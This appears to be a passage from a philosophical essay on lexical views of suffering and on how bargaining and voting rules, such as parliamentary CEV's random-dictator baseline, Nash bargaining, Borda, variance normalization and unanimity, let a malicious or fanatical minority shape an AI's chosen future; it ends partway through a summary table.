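The best-known argument against lexical views uses a series of small changes. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* gives an example that begins with someone burning at 500 degrees Celsius for a day. Each step lowers the temperature by 10 degrees and makes the suffering last ten times as long, so the second case is 490 degrees for 10 days. After 45 steps, the person is uncomfortably hot at 50 degrees for 10⁴⁵ days. If each case is worse than the one before, the last must be worse than the first, and enough mild discomfort would be worse than a day of burning.

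This counts only against lexicality between bad things. Someone could reject such lexicality and still think that no amount of good outweighs a day of burning. But Mogensen's argument relies on a lexical premise about bad lives, and a similar series might link extreme suffering to pains that nearly everyone thinks a good life can outweigh.

A defender could say that one of the steps isn't small in the relevant sense. Knutsson reports Justin Klocksiem's view that discomfort becomes real pain at some threshold, and that no amount of discomfort is as bad as a long enough episode of pain. Mozaffar Qizilbash seems to hold that the boundary is vague, so serious illness could be worse than any amount of non-serious illness without any particular illness being worse than any amount of a slightly milder one. Erik Carlson objects that anyone who calls every step marginal is assuming from the start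 that lexicality is false.

Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, gives a more surprising reply. Suppose three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. In a series that runs from one stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of torment, enough repetitions of each item outweigh a single instance of the next, yet no number of stubbed toes outweighs three seconds of torment. Vinding takes this from a result of Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Their *Millian Superiorities* also shows that any such series must still contain one sort of break, a step at which some number of one item is worse than any number of the item before it. In Vinding's series, that step is from the stubbed toe to one second of torment.

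Mogensen's derivation shows that this reply needs a further assumption. If one second of torment is no worse than *k* stubbed toes, and each second is equally bad whatever else happens, then three seconds are no worse than 3*k* stubbed toes. Vinding's example therefore works only if the third second adds more badness than the first. That is believable within one life, where pain can build up until it is unbearable, but harder to believe about strangers in separate worlds, since the badness of one victim's torture would have to depend on how many others were being tortured elsewhere.

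Some critics think our intuitions about such cases are unreliable because nobody can imagine 10⁴⁵ days of anything. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, raises the opposite worry of "intensity neglect", which is that most of us also have little idea what burning for a day would be like. Both worries are reasons to distrust the comparison, but neither shows which side we have underestimated.

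### Whether a cruel corner spoils the rest

Everything above treats the value of the future as a sum, or as a ranking that gives suffering priority. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes for which the two differ "organic unities". *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) introduces the idea with the value of a life. One might think that a life which gets steadily better is worth more than a life with the same days in reverse, even though the values of the days add up to the same total.

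For the estate, the idea adds a term *u* for the value of the combination:

*V* = (1 − *s*) − *s* · *h* + *u*

If *s* is one per cent and *h* is 1, the total is 0.98 + *u*. A small evil could then spoil a large good without any great suffering, but only if *u* were below −0.98. Moore's principle allows this but gives no reason to expect it. A combination can also be better than its parts. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore discusses "mixed goods", which are good on the whole although they have an essential part that is evil. A fanatic could also use the principle to claim that a world is better when sinners suffer in it.

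Moore also thought that a part keeps its own value whatever whole it belongs to. On his view, the cruel corner can make the world that contains both it and the hospital less good, but not the hospital itself. This seems right for cruelty that nobody else knows about. If a patient in town recovers while the malicious heir torments someone in a distant galaxy, her recovery is surely as good as it would have been without the cruelty. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle itself.

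The case for a negative *u* is stronger if the other heirs know what is happening and enjoy themselves regardless, which arguably makes their happiness worth less. If it loses a fraction *c* of its value, the total is (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) − *s* · *h*. With *c* at one half, *s* at one per cent and *h* at 1, that is 0.485. The group loses more than half of the possible value because of one malicious man, although nearly all of the loss comes from the attitude of the other ninety-nine. The total is still positive, and with *h* this low it becomes negative only if complacent happiness is worth almost nothing.

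Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a joyful, beautiful city where everyone's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room. All the citizens learn about her. Most accept it, but a few leave and never return. If the city has 100,000 people and everyone except the child has a life worth one unit, the sum is negative only if the child's life is worse than −99,999. Many readers nevertheless sympathise with those who leave, and some philosophers take this as evidence that no amount of happiness could compensate for her suffering.

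Mogensen doubts that the case shows this. Leaving does nothing for the child, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to make the world better. He thinks we admire those who walk away because they refuse to be complicit in a wrong. To test this, he imagines a version in which the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy the city. In that version, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. Mayerfeld considers an earlier version of the case by William James and says that his own judgment stays the same even when nobody uses the victim as a means.

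Nobody in Omelas wants the child to suffer for its own sake. To make the story fit the malicious heir, we would have to give him control of the locked room, let him enjoy the child's misery, and suppose that the citizens neither gain from it nor know about it. The citizens would then have no part in the wrong, and their happiness would not be complacent. Anyone who still thinks the city is worse than no city at all must believe that its happiness cannot outweigh what happens to the child.

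## Why bargaining can give a malicious minority far more than its share

A malicious heir who acts alone can spend only his own million on cruelty. If the heirs must all agree on one plan, the others may pay him so much not to hurt anyone that he ends up with far more than a million. How much they pay depends on what they expect to happen if the talks fail.

In parliamentary CEV (PCEV), delegates bargain as if failing to agree would put one random participant in charge of everything. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg argues that this belief gives a huge advantage to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Yudkowsky accepted the argument in his 2023 note on Arbital.

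### What the others would pay to avoid the draw

Suppose the ninety-nine ordinary heirs all want the same plan for the estate, so it doesn't matter which of them wins the draw. If one of them wins, they get 1. If the malicious heir wins, he spends the whole estate on harm and they get −*h*. Without a deal, they therefore expect

(1 − *s*) − *s* · *h* = 1 − *s*(1 + *h*)

Now they offer him a fraction *x* of the estate, on condition that he does no harm with it. They see no value in whatever he buys, so they are left with 1 − *x*. They prefer this to the draw as long as *x* is below

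*x* = *s*(1 + *h*)

With *s* at one per cent and *h* at 10, they would give up up to 11 per cent of the estate. With *h* at 100, the formula gives 101 per cent, so they would hand over everything, because being left with zero is better for them than the draw, which is worth −0.01.

Yudkowsky's note gives only the second case. He imagines that one per cent of the population wants to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. He concludes that this one per cent "can steal the entire future". Neither he nor Cederborg gives the general formula, but it follows from the same assumptions.

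At a ratio of 10, conceding 11 per cent is no worse by the others' own values than letting the malicious heir spend his own million on cruelty. But PCEV never holds the draw that would make this payment reasonable insurance. In Newberry and Ord's design, the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. With one vote against ninety-nine, the malicious heir could never have taken control, yet the others give up eleven million dollars to prevent it.

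Newberry and Ord wanted every party to have a reason to keep offering concessions until the lottery "contains no ballots they would strongly want to avoid being drawn". This works well for a minority with an unusual but harmless wish. But if one heir is malicious, the others most want to avoid his ballot, so they make him the most generous offers. A kind heir who would run the estate just as the others would gets nothing extra, because nobody minds if he wins.

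### Where the talks would settle

The formula gives the most the others would concede, but they may be able to reach a deal by conceding less. The standard way to predict a settlement is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give a simple example in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. If one deal gives two parties gains of 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6, the products are 16 and 12, so the rule selects the equal gains.

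Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. Changing the units of someone's utility must not change the result. It must be impossible to make one party better off without making another worse off. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. And removing an option the parties would not have chosen must not change the result.

To apply the rule, treat the ninety-nine as one party and the malicious heir as the other. Suppose he values a dollar for harmless purposes as much as a dollar for harm, and count the whole estate as 1 for him. The draw is then worth *s* to him and a deal is worth *x*, so he gains *x* − *s*. The others gain *s*(1 + *h*) − *x*. The product of the two gains is largest when *x* is halfway between *s* and *s*(1 + *h*), which is

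*x* = *s*(1 + *h*/2)

Yudkowsky's note and Cederborg's post don't include this calculation either. These are the results for a malicious heir with a one per cent share.

| Harm ratio *h* | Most the others would concede | Two-party Nash bargain | Nash bargain if each would keep his own share and use it harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| 100 | everything | 51% | 1% |

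When *h* is 0, he is merely indifferent and gets exactly his share. When *h* is 100, he gets just over half the estate with one per cent of the influence.

The assumption that he values harmful and harmless spending equally keeps these figures low. Suppose instead that *h* is 10 and he gets six times as much satisfaction from a dollar spent on harm as from one spent harmlessly. The draw is then worth as much to him as six per cent of the estate for harmless use, so he won't accept less, and the Nash bargain rises to 8.5 per cent. If the factor is more than 11, he wants more than 11 per cent to give up the draw, which the others won't pay, so any deal he accepts must include some actual cruelty.

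On the other hand, the figures are high because they count the ninety-nine as a single party. If all hundred heirs bargain separately, the Nash rule multiplies a hundred gains, and ninety-nine of them shrink whenever the malicious heir's portion grows. His portion is then *s*(1 + *s* · *h*), which is 1.1 per cent when *h* is 10 and 2 per cent when *h* is 100. He still gets more than his share, but he doesn't get the whole estate until *h* reaches 9,900. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash rule in which parties can have different weights, and weights in proportion to shares give the same figures as separate bargaining.

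Yudkowsky's example shows how much the others would be willing to concede to avoid the draw, which may be much more than they end up conceding. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that Newberry and Ord don't say which formal model of bargaining suits their parliament, and without one nobody can say exactly how much they would concede under PCEV.

The problem isn't peculiar to Nash's rule. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) characterises a rule that rescales each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the best alternative, then selects the option with the highest total. Under this rule, the more a party fears disagreement, the less each per cent of the estate counts on its rescaled utility. Suppose the ninety-nine and the malicious heir again bargain as two parties. With *h* at 10, the others' utility before rescaling runs only from 0.89 to 1, so each per cent of the estate is a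 large part of that range, and he gets no more than his original one per cent. With *h* at 100, the range runs from −0.01 to 1. Each per cent then counts for slightly less on their scale than on his, so the total is highest when he gets everything.

### A peaceful disagreement point

Suppose that if the talks fail, each heir leaves with his own million and may not use it to hurt anyone. Without a deal, the malicious heir has *s* and the others have 1 − *s*. Anything extra for him would come out of their share, so they have no reason to agree to it. He gets *s*, and the loss is proportional to his share, whatever *h* is. If he offers them part of his million for permission to hurt them, they need to accept only if they would rather have the money.

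Kaczmarek and colleagues use a similar starting point for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In their "moral marketplace", each theory gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to its probability, and its representative can spend that share without anyone's consent. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Neither representative would gain from a contract, so Jane splits the money in proportion to her confidence in each theory.

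They note that the split is attractive partly because soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming. A malicious heir's spending, however, does affect the others. If he is free to spend his million on cruelty and would do so, the others can expect (1 − *s*) − *s* · *h* when talks fail. That is the same as they expected from the lottery, so they make the same concessions. Replacing the lottery with private property therefore does not by itself reduce those concessions. To reduce them, the disagreement point must also prevent him from doing harm, which requires somebody able to enforce the rule.

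### The fanatics and the heretics

Cederborg's fanatics, who sincerely want heretics to suffer, won't take money instead. They are few, and they regard everyone else as a heretic. Cederborg assumes that the delegates represent everyone perfectly, so nothing goes wrong because an AI has misunderstood what somebody wants. The parliament holds a single vote on what kind of successor AI to build. (Separate votes on separate questions could lead it to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.)

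The fanatics most want the outcome Cederborg calls MP, for "maximum punishment", in which the AI hurts all heretics as much as it can. They would settle for LP, a "lesser punishment", if it were much more likely. Without a deal, their delegates will vote for MP, because they believe that even a few votes give it some chance of winning. The heretics' delegates believe this too, and they can remove the danger only by offering the fanatics something better than a small chance of MP. Most of them therefore agree to vote for LP, which wins by an overwhelming majority even though almost nobody wanted it.

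The lesser punishment can be horrific. In one version, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that that heretic cares about them as much as possible. It then subjects them all to the worst treatment the heretic can comprehend, for 10¹⁵ years of experience. The argument requires only that a sufficiently clever AI could think of something far worse.

A made-up example shows why the heretics could agree to this. Suppose one person in a hundred is a fanatic. For the heretics, the future they want is worth 1, LP is worth −1,000 and MP is worth −1,000,000. For the fanatics, MP is worth 1, LP is worth 0.5 and no punishment is worth 0. Without a deal, the expected value is 0.99 − 10,000, or about −9,999, for the heretics and 0.01 for the fanatics. LP is therefore much better for the heretics than no deal, and it is better for the fanatics too.

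Suppose there is also a milder punishment, which the heretics would prefer to LP, worth −10 to them and 0.02 to the fanatics. Both sides prefer it to the draw, but the two-party Nash rule still selects LP, because the product of the two sides' gains is about 4,410 for LP and about 100 for the milder punishment. Measured from the draw, which is worth −9,999 to the heretics, LP takes them 90 per cent of the way to the future they want, and the milder punishment takes them 99.9 per cent of the way. That difference is small on this scale, while the fanatics gain 49 times as much from LP as from the milder punishment. This is why Cederborg says that PCEV would treat the heretics as "essentially indifferent" between LP and what they really want.

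If every delegate counts as a separate party, the milder punishment wins with these numbers. But LP wins again if MP is a thousand times worse, so fairer bargaining weights protect the heretics only if there is a limit to how bad MP can be.

The delegates' fear of MP also explains why more extreme cruelty gets a larger concession. In the estate example, an heir who wants to do one unit of harm for each unit of good the others could do gets 1.5 per cent in the two-party Nash bargain, while one who wants to do 100 units of harm for each unit of good gets 51 per cent. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Cederborg and Chi likewise write that the greatest advantage goes to any group that wants everyone else to suffer as much as possible.

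Newberry and Ord argued that their parliament is less vulnerable to fanaticism than simply adding up what each theory says is at stake, because a theory cannot win more delegates by claiming that every decision is enormously important. Kaczmarek and colleagues likewise show that multiplying one party's utilities by any positive number leaves the Nash solution unchanged. Both points are correct, but neither property protects the heretics. The fanatics gain because of what they would do to other people, not because they care more intensely about their own cause.

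### Objections to the argument

A common objection is that there is a limit to how bad anything can be for a person. If LP is already close to that limit, MP can't be much worse, and the heretics have no reason to accept LP to avoid a small chance of MP. Suppose the worst possible outcome is −1,000 and LP is −990. The draw is then worth 0.99 − 10, or −9.01, so the heretics would refuse LP.

This is a good answer to the most extreme version of Cederborg's example, because his conclusion about LP depends on the heretics' utilities being able to go lower than LP's. If utility has a floor, MP need not have a much lower utility than LP, even if MP is a greater horror designed by a far more intelligent AI and LP contains only horrors a heretic can understand.

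The objection doesn't solve the estate's problem. With a malicious share of one per cent and a floor of −1,000, the heirs would still accept any certain outcome above −9.01, which could be considerably worse than having no estate. They would reject every outcome below zero only if the floor were −99 or higher. Yudkowsky's example, in which they concede everything, needs a floor of only −100.

The fanatics can also offer to spare heretics who convert. Suppose half the heretics are willing. They escape the danger of MP by voting with the fanatics to punish the other half. If fanatics are one per cent of the population and the heretics divide evenly, this coalition has 50.5 per cent of the votes and wins. The remaining heretics can't make an equally safe offer, because they can't stop the fanatics from voting for MP. The converts only have to fear MP more than they dislike converting and letting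 the others suffer, so they don't have to compare one unimaginable horror with another.

Another objection is that the argument is a case of "Pascal's mugging". In the original thought experiment, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to do astronomical harm if you refuse. Someone who multiplies that harm by the tiny probability that he is telling the truth may conclude that they should pay. Most people think this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, and the heretics may seem to be making the same mistake.

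But probabilities of one in a hundred or one in a thousand are not tiny in this sense. People insure their houses against less likely events. The charge is stronger against a single sadist among eight billion people, whose harm ratio would have to be around eight billion for the others to concede everything. Even then, the victim of the mugging can doubt the stranger's story, whereas the rules of the parliament require the delegates to believe in the lottery.

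Others object that a well-designed procedure would never let anyone gain from wanting to do harm, so if PCEV does, it must be badly designed. Cederborg agrees, and his argument is meant to show this. He also proposes giving each person a say over which preferences about them count. Yudkowsky agrees too, calling the argument "more-than-sufficient reason" to reject the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, perhaps including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

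It is harder to say what should count as rewarding harm, because the fanatics do not think they are extracting anything. They see a world in which heretics go unpunished as a moral disaster, and LP as a painful compromise. A procedure that treats all preferences alike gives no grounds for discounting theirs. Removing their advantage requires either choosing a different starting point for the talks or treating a wish for someone else's suffering differently from other wishes.

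### Why refusing to pay works only against threats

An heir who isn't cruel could try to get the same concessions by bluffing. If he convinces the others that he would ruin them after winning the draw, the two-party Nash bargain gives him six per cent with *h* at 10, just as if he meant it. In 1953, Nash analysed a bargaining game in which such threats are part of the strategy. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains, the players choose what they would do if they failed to agree, and then receive the Nash bargain calculated from those choices. A player may therefore choose an action he would hate to carry out because it gets him a better deal. The model assumes that the players would carry out their threats.

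Suppose the others have a firm policy of ignoring threats, and the bluffer knows it. If he wins the draw, he gains nothing from hurting them, so he takes the estate and leaves them alone. They expect 0.99, compared with 0.94 if they had given him six per cent.

With a malicious heir, the same policy gives them 0.89, because he will still hurt them if he wins the draw. They do better by paying him, as long as they believe in the draw. Cederborg stresses that the fanatics' position is moral and not strategic, so resolving never to give in to extortion doesn't help the heretics.

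*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) studies two players who know that if they fail to agree, one of them will decide everything, each with an equal chance. The winner can choose any outcome unless another would be just as good for him and better for the other player. This rules out the threatener's revenge, since he would be just as happy keeping the money and leaving everyone alone, but it allows the malicious heir's cruelty, because every gentler outcome is worse for him.

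Under the restriction, a very small preference can also make a large difference to an heir's portion. An heir who valued harm and harmless spending exactly equally would have to choose the harmless option, so he would lose his advantage in the bargain and receive one per cent. If he preferred harm by any margin, he would be allowed to choose it, and his portion would return to about six per cent.

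In an ordinary negotiation, the others may not be able to tell whether a man who says he wants people to suffer is bluffing. PCEV would have less trouble with bluffers, because its delegates represent what people would actually want rather than what they say they want. But this doesn't help against someone who really does want others to suffer.

A threatener might also turn himself into a malicious agent. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups could modify themselves, or make binding commitments, so that they would produce things others consider bad unless they received concessions. An heir who expects a PCEV-style bargain could try to make himself sincerely hate the others before the talks begin. Once he has succeeded, refusing him concessions no longer prevents the harm. The others would need to announce in advance that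 they won't make concessions to hatred acquired this way, and they would need a way to tell it from lifelong hatred.

### Why the rule was safe for moral theories

The random-dictator baseline looks much less dangerous in the setting Bostrom, Newberry and Ord intended it for. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent confidence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, and divides the rest between two theories on which animals matter and one that forbids eating pork. The delegates for human welfare want the pie because Kira would enjoy it most. The other delegates strongly oppose it, and those who care about clams oppose the linguine. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so the parliament will probably choose that.

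The theories' delegates disagree about dinner, but none of them aims to frustrate the others. If the curry tasted as good as the pie, the human-welfare delegates would gladly switch. A fanatic, by contrast, would reject a future without punishment even if it were just as pleasant for him.

Theories that one person takes seriously can still be directly opposed. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider another version of Jane, who gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory that favours creating happy people and to anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. The utilitarian theory recommends funding a fertility programme, and anti-natalism recommends funding a contraception programme. Giving everything to the fertility programme is worth 10 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under anti-natalism, and these values are reversed for the contraception programme. A fair draw between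 the two programmes therefore has an expected value of 0 under either theory. Malaria nets are worth 3 under both, so the bargain is to fund the nets.

The harm ratio here is only 1, because each theory's preferred project does as much harm by the other theory's standards as the other theory's own project would do good. If Jane had only one per cent credence in anti-natalism, the utilitarian delegate would concede at most two per cent of Jane's money to avoid the draw. The anti-natalist delegate wants fewer births and has no wish to make utilitarians unhappy, so he doesn't object to a plan that both delegates like.

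Cederborg and Chi acknowledge that a theory on which other theories should suffer would gain the same advantage in a moral parliament. But one person is unlikely to believe such a theory, and could deny it delegates by rejecting it. PCEV gives every person a delegate, even if nobody else finds that person's wishes plausible. The fanatics therefore keep their one per cent of the seats even if the heretics are certain that they are wrong.

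## How the decision rule fixes what a small minority can do

The fanatics' one per cent of the seats gave them so much influence only because the delegates believed that a lottery would follow if they failed to agree. In an ordinary majority vote, the same one per cent would usually give them no influence.

### Majority votes

If the heirs vote on whether to spend the estate on the hospital or on cruelty, the malicious heir loses by 99 votes to one. The others can then use the whole estate as they like, so it is worth 1 to them. They do slightly better than if an indifferent heir took his million and buried it.

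The result is the same under any rule that meets the Condorcet criterion, which requires that an option win if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. If the ninety-nine agree on a plan, that plan beats every other plan, however the malicious heir votes.

The criterion offers no protection against a united majority of 51 per cent with a faint wish to hurt the rest. As Cederborg explains in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), the majority's favourite outcome beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so it must win, however little they care. If hurting the minority is worth 0.01 to each of 51 heirs and −100 to each of the other 49, and these units are comparable, the total is about −4,899. Letting people vote on lotteries, as in a version of the criterion by the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant, wouldn't help, because the majority would choose a lottery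 in which its favourite outcome is certain.

Parliaments take majority votes all the time without such results. Cederborg argues that this is because an elected majority can't oppress 49 per cent of the population without loss or risk. Constitutions restrain it and the minority may start a civil war, so a majority that barely cares about the persecution won't vote for it. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the persecution without any loss to the majority. Majority rule in ordinary politics is therefore safe partly because of constraints outside the voting rule.

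The imaginary lottery of parliamentary CEV would restore some of the risk. The 51 would then drop their mild wish, because they would not accept a 49 per cent chance of losing everything for it. But the same lottery gave the fanatics their advantage, and removing it leaves the 49 per cent unprotected again.

A bare majority has less power under some other voting rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three standard methods each produce a different winner. One of the methods, the Borda count, gives an option two points for each voter who ranks it first and one point for each who ranks it second. Suppose 51 heirs rank cruelty first, peace second and burning the estate last, while the other 49 rank peace first, burning second and cruelty last.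 Peace gets 149 points and cruelty gets 102, so peace wins even though a majority prefers cruelty.

That result depends on the other options on the ballot. If the ballot lists 25 slightly different versions of the cruelty, and the 49 rank them in the opposite order to the 51, the majority's favourite version beats peace by 1,326 points to 1,325. Such dependence is hard to avoid. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule for combining rankings can't meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, a rule that avoids dictators, oligarchies and vetoes must let the choice between two options depend partly on how people rank other options.

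The sensitivity to near-copies already matters in practice. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under idealised conditions the usual method ranks answers by their Borda scores, so near-identical answers can change the ranking. Many developers first replace each comparison with the majority's verdict. The method then ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so 51 per cent who all agree again determine the ranking.

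### When the others are divided

So far the ninety-nine have agreed with one another. If they split 50 to 49, the malicious heir's single vote can decide the result.

Political scientists measure voting power by how often a voter can change the outcome. *Voting power*, an online introduction to the subject, gives the example of three states with 49, 49 and 2 votes, where 51 are needed to win. No state can win alone, but any two can win together, so the state with 2 votes is as useful an ally as either of the others.

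The two best-known measures both give each state a third of the power. The Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given state left, and there are two of these for each state. The Shapley–Shubik index takes every possible order of the states, adds their votes one state at a time, and counts how often each state brings the total to 51. Each state does so in two of the six orders.

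*Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie 2011) uses blocs of 50, 49 and 1, again with 51 votes needed. Every winning coalition must now include the largest bloc and at least one of the others. The bloc with one per cent of the votes therefore has as much power as the bloc with 49 per cent. Each has a fifth of the total on the Banzhaf index and a sixth on the Shapley–Shubik index. A larger share can also give its holder no power. In the original European Economic Community, Luxembourg had one vote out of 17, or about six per cent, and a proposal needed 12. Every other member had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

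Napel (2017) warns in *Voting Power* that these indices don't predict what will happen in a particular vote. The Banzhaf calculation treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. On that assumption, one heir among a hundred is decisive about eight per cent of the time if a proposal needs 51 votes. If each of the others instead has a 40 per cent chance of supporting a cruel proposal, he is decisive about 0.9 per cent of the time. If none of them would ever support it, he is never decisive.

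He may still trade his vote on other matters. Suppose two blocs of 49 each value their own plan at 1, their rival's plan at 0.5 and a compromise at 0.8. A malicious bloc of two offers its votes to whichever large bloc will permit a cruelty that leaves both large blocs worse off by 0.3. The bloc that accepts gets its own plan but ends up with 0.7, less than the 0.8 it would get from the compromise. If the two large blocs trust each other, they will both refuse. But a bloc that expects its rival to accept expects to end up with only 0.2, so it has a reason to accept first. The malicious bloc's power then depends on the distrust between the other two, which neither index measures.

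### Adding up what people want

A majority vote doesn't measure how much people care. The group could instead choose the option with the highest total utility, but it would first need to put everyone's utilities on a common scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively recommends rescaling each person's utilities to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from that person's mean. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has a variance of zero and no influence. Equal variance puts everybody else at the same distance from indifference, and in that sense gives them an "equal say".

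One purpose of the method is to restrain fanatical views. For example, someone might be 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism but have 0.0001 per cent credence in the view that lying is wrong unless it saves an astronomical number of lives. If she counted the stakes as each theory describes them, the second theory would settle almost every decision about lying. Equal variance limits how large a theory's stakes can be overall.

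Cederborg shows that among people, the same method can put one person in complete control. He imagines Bob, who gives the highest utility to exactly one option and the lowest to all the rest. If there are *N* options that count equally, and Bob gives his favourite 1 and the others 0, his mean is 1/*N*. His standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is √(*N* − 1)/*N*. Measured in standard deviations, his favourite is ahead of every other option by

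*N*/√(*N* − 1) ≈ √*N*

If someone's utilities are spread evenly from worst to best, the gap between the two ends is only about 3.46 standard deviations, however many options there are. With a million options, Bob's gap is about 1,000 standard deviations. He therefore outweighs about 289 such people, even if they all agree on the best option and rank his favourite last.

He needs about 118,000 options to outweigh the other ninety-nine heirs, and about 8 × 10²⁰ to outweigh eight billion people. Cederborg considers AI designs that differ in how many votes they give each person's delegate, from zero to 10²⁰. Varying the votes of just two people already produces about 10⁴⁰ designs, far more than 8 × 10²⁰.

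Ordinary people can't match Bob's gap because they consider many options good and many bad. For example, someone who wants large numbers of people to lead pleasant lives would be almost as happy with slightly different people or slightly different houses. The method is much less dangerous when one person is weighing moral theories, since he usually considers only a few actions. With ten options, Bob would outweigh about one ordinary person.

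Bob has an advantage because his wish is narrow, not because it is malicious. If a fraction *p* of the options would satisfy someone completely and he is indifferent among the rest, his gap is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). A sadist content with any of a tenth of the options has a gap of 3.3, slightly less than an ordinary person's. A harmless collector who wants the world arranged in one exact way would have as much power as Bob, but if Bob's one option is a world of torment, he gets that world in full.

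The result also depends on how the group counts options. If it treats worlds that differ only by a chair as one option, *N* falls and Bob has less influence. *Statistical normalization methods* proposes weighting each option by the probability a decision-maker gave it before seeing any evidence. Bob would still have great influence under this weighting if his favourite started with a tiny probability. Different people may also start with different probabilities.

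A simpler method sets everyone's best option at 1 and their worst at 0. Bob can then add only one unit to his favourite, while the ninety-nine can together add 99 to another plan, so he loses. But *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example in which this method also favours a small minority. Sophie has one per cent confidence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. This lie is at the bottom of the ban's scale, while her family's deaths take up only a minute part of the utilitarian scale, so under this method she should not lie.

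A malicious heir could benefit in the same way. If he cares only about whether the others suffer some particular cruelty, he can outvote them as long as each of them would lose less than about one per cent of their range. If the worst option is the worst thing a powerful AI could do, a year in prison might well be a loss of less than one per cent, so the method would protect the others from the worst torments but not necessarily from prison.

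*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a search for a principled scale that produced no clear winner. It also notes that no scale is immune to lying unless it gives one person all the power or sometimes chooses an option that everyone likes less than another. Under equal variance, an ordinary heir could gain by claiming to be as single-minded as Bob. CEV could detect that lie, as it could detect a bluff, but this would not protect against a real Bob, because he would be telling the truth.

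### When everyone must agree

The heretics would be safe from all these dangers if the group could choose only Pareto improvements on its starting point. Torture makes its victims worse off, so the fanatics could never vote for it. But the others would also need the malicious heir's consent to anything they wanted.

He may have a price. Suppose he dislikes each unit of good that the others get as much as losing *r* units of his own, and he keeps whatever part of the estate they don't get. If the others receive a fraction *y*, he agrees only if 1 − *y* is at least *r* · *y*. They can therefore get at most

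*y* = 1/(1 + *r*)

If *r* is 1, they can get half the estate. If *r* is 99, they can get one per cent and he takes the rest. Unanimity gives the largest payments to people who are almost impossible to satisfy.

If only Pareto improvements are permitted, one person who is impossible to satisfy can block every action. A man might believe that a powerful AI would have a duty to punish heretics, and that a world governed by an AI which neglects this duty is worse than the world we have now. He would reject every future without the punishment, and at least one heretic would reject every future with it, so no Pareto improvement is left. Cederborg concludes that for a group as large as humanity, the set of permitted actions would always be empty. He adds that even doing nothing wouldn't be permitted, because an inactive AI would still make things worse for somebody.

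If the set is empty, the heirs never get the estate. A man with one per cent of the influence deprives them of 100 per cent of the possible value, but the total is zero, not negative. Under unanimity, a malicious member can prevent good things from happening but can't make the group do harm. How bad that is depends on what happens without an agreement, and if the alternative is a war or a famine, a veto can be disastrous.

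One reply is that nobody would keep such a preference after informed reflection. Heretics already go unpunished, so it is odd to reject a better world because they would still go unpunished in it. The man would also accept an AI that punished enough people, so he doesn't object to powerful AI as such. Perhaps his idea of heresy depends on false beliefs about the universe, or his principles contradict one another. If he corrected these mistakes, he might be glad to let the others have their better world.

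But his position is less odd than it seems. He objects to a powerful agent that could punish heretics and chooses not to, and no such agent exists today. Many people make similar judgments in ordinary life. They may think badly of a man who watches a serious crime and can't be bothered to call the police, whatever good he does later. A judgment like that doesn't rest on a long argument, so there may be no mistaken step for reflection to correct. Building an AI that can't punish anyone wouldn't help either, since he could see that as evading the same duty.

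Reflection also has to change the mind of everyone who holds the view, because one person is enough to block an agreement. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people hold it at first, and reflection removes it in 99.9 per cent of cases. If the cases are independent, about eight people will keep it, and the chance that nobody does is roughly 0.03 per cent. The reply is much stronger if the cases aren't independent. For example, all 8,000 might be making the same mistake, which anyone who thought for long enough might discover.

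### One share, five rules

The table shows what the estate is worth to the other heirs when the harm ratio *h* is 10 and malicious heirs hold different shares of the influence. The other heirs agree on one plan and the malicious heirs on another. In the bargain, the malicious heirs value harmless spending as much as harm. In the scaled sum, they want one exact, maximally cruel plan out of a very large number of options. Under unanimity, they reject any plan that doesn't include punishment.

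| Rule | 1% malicious | 10% malicious | 51% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
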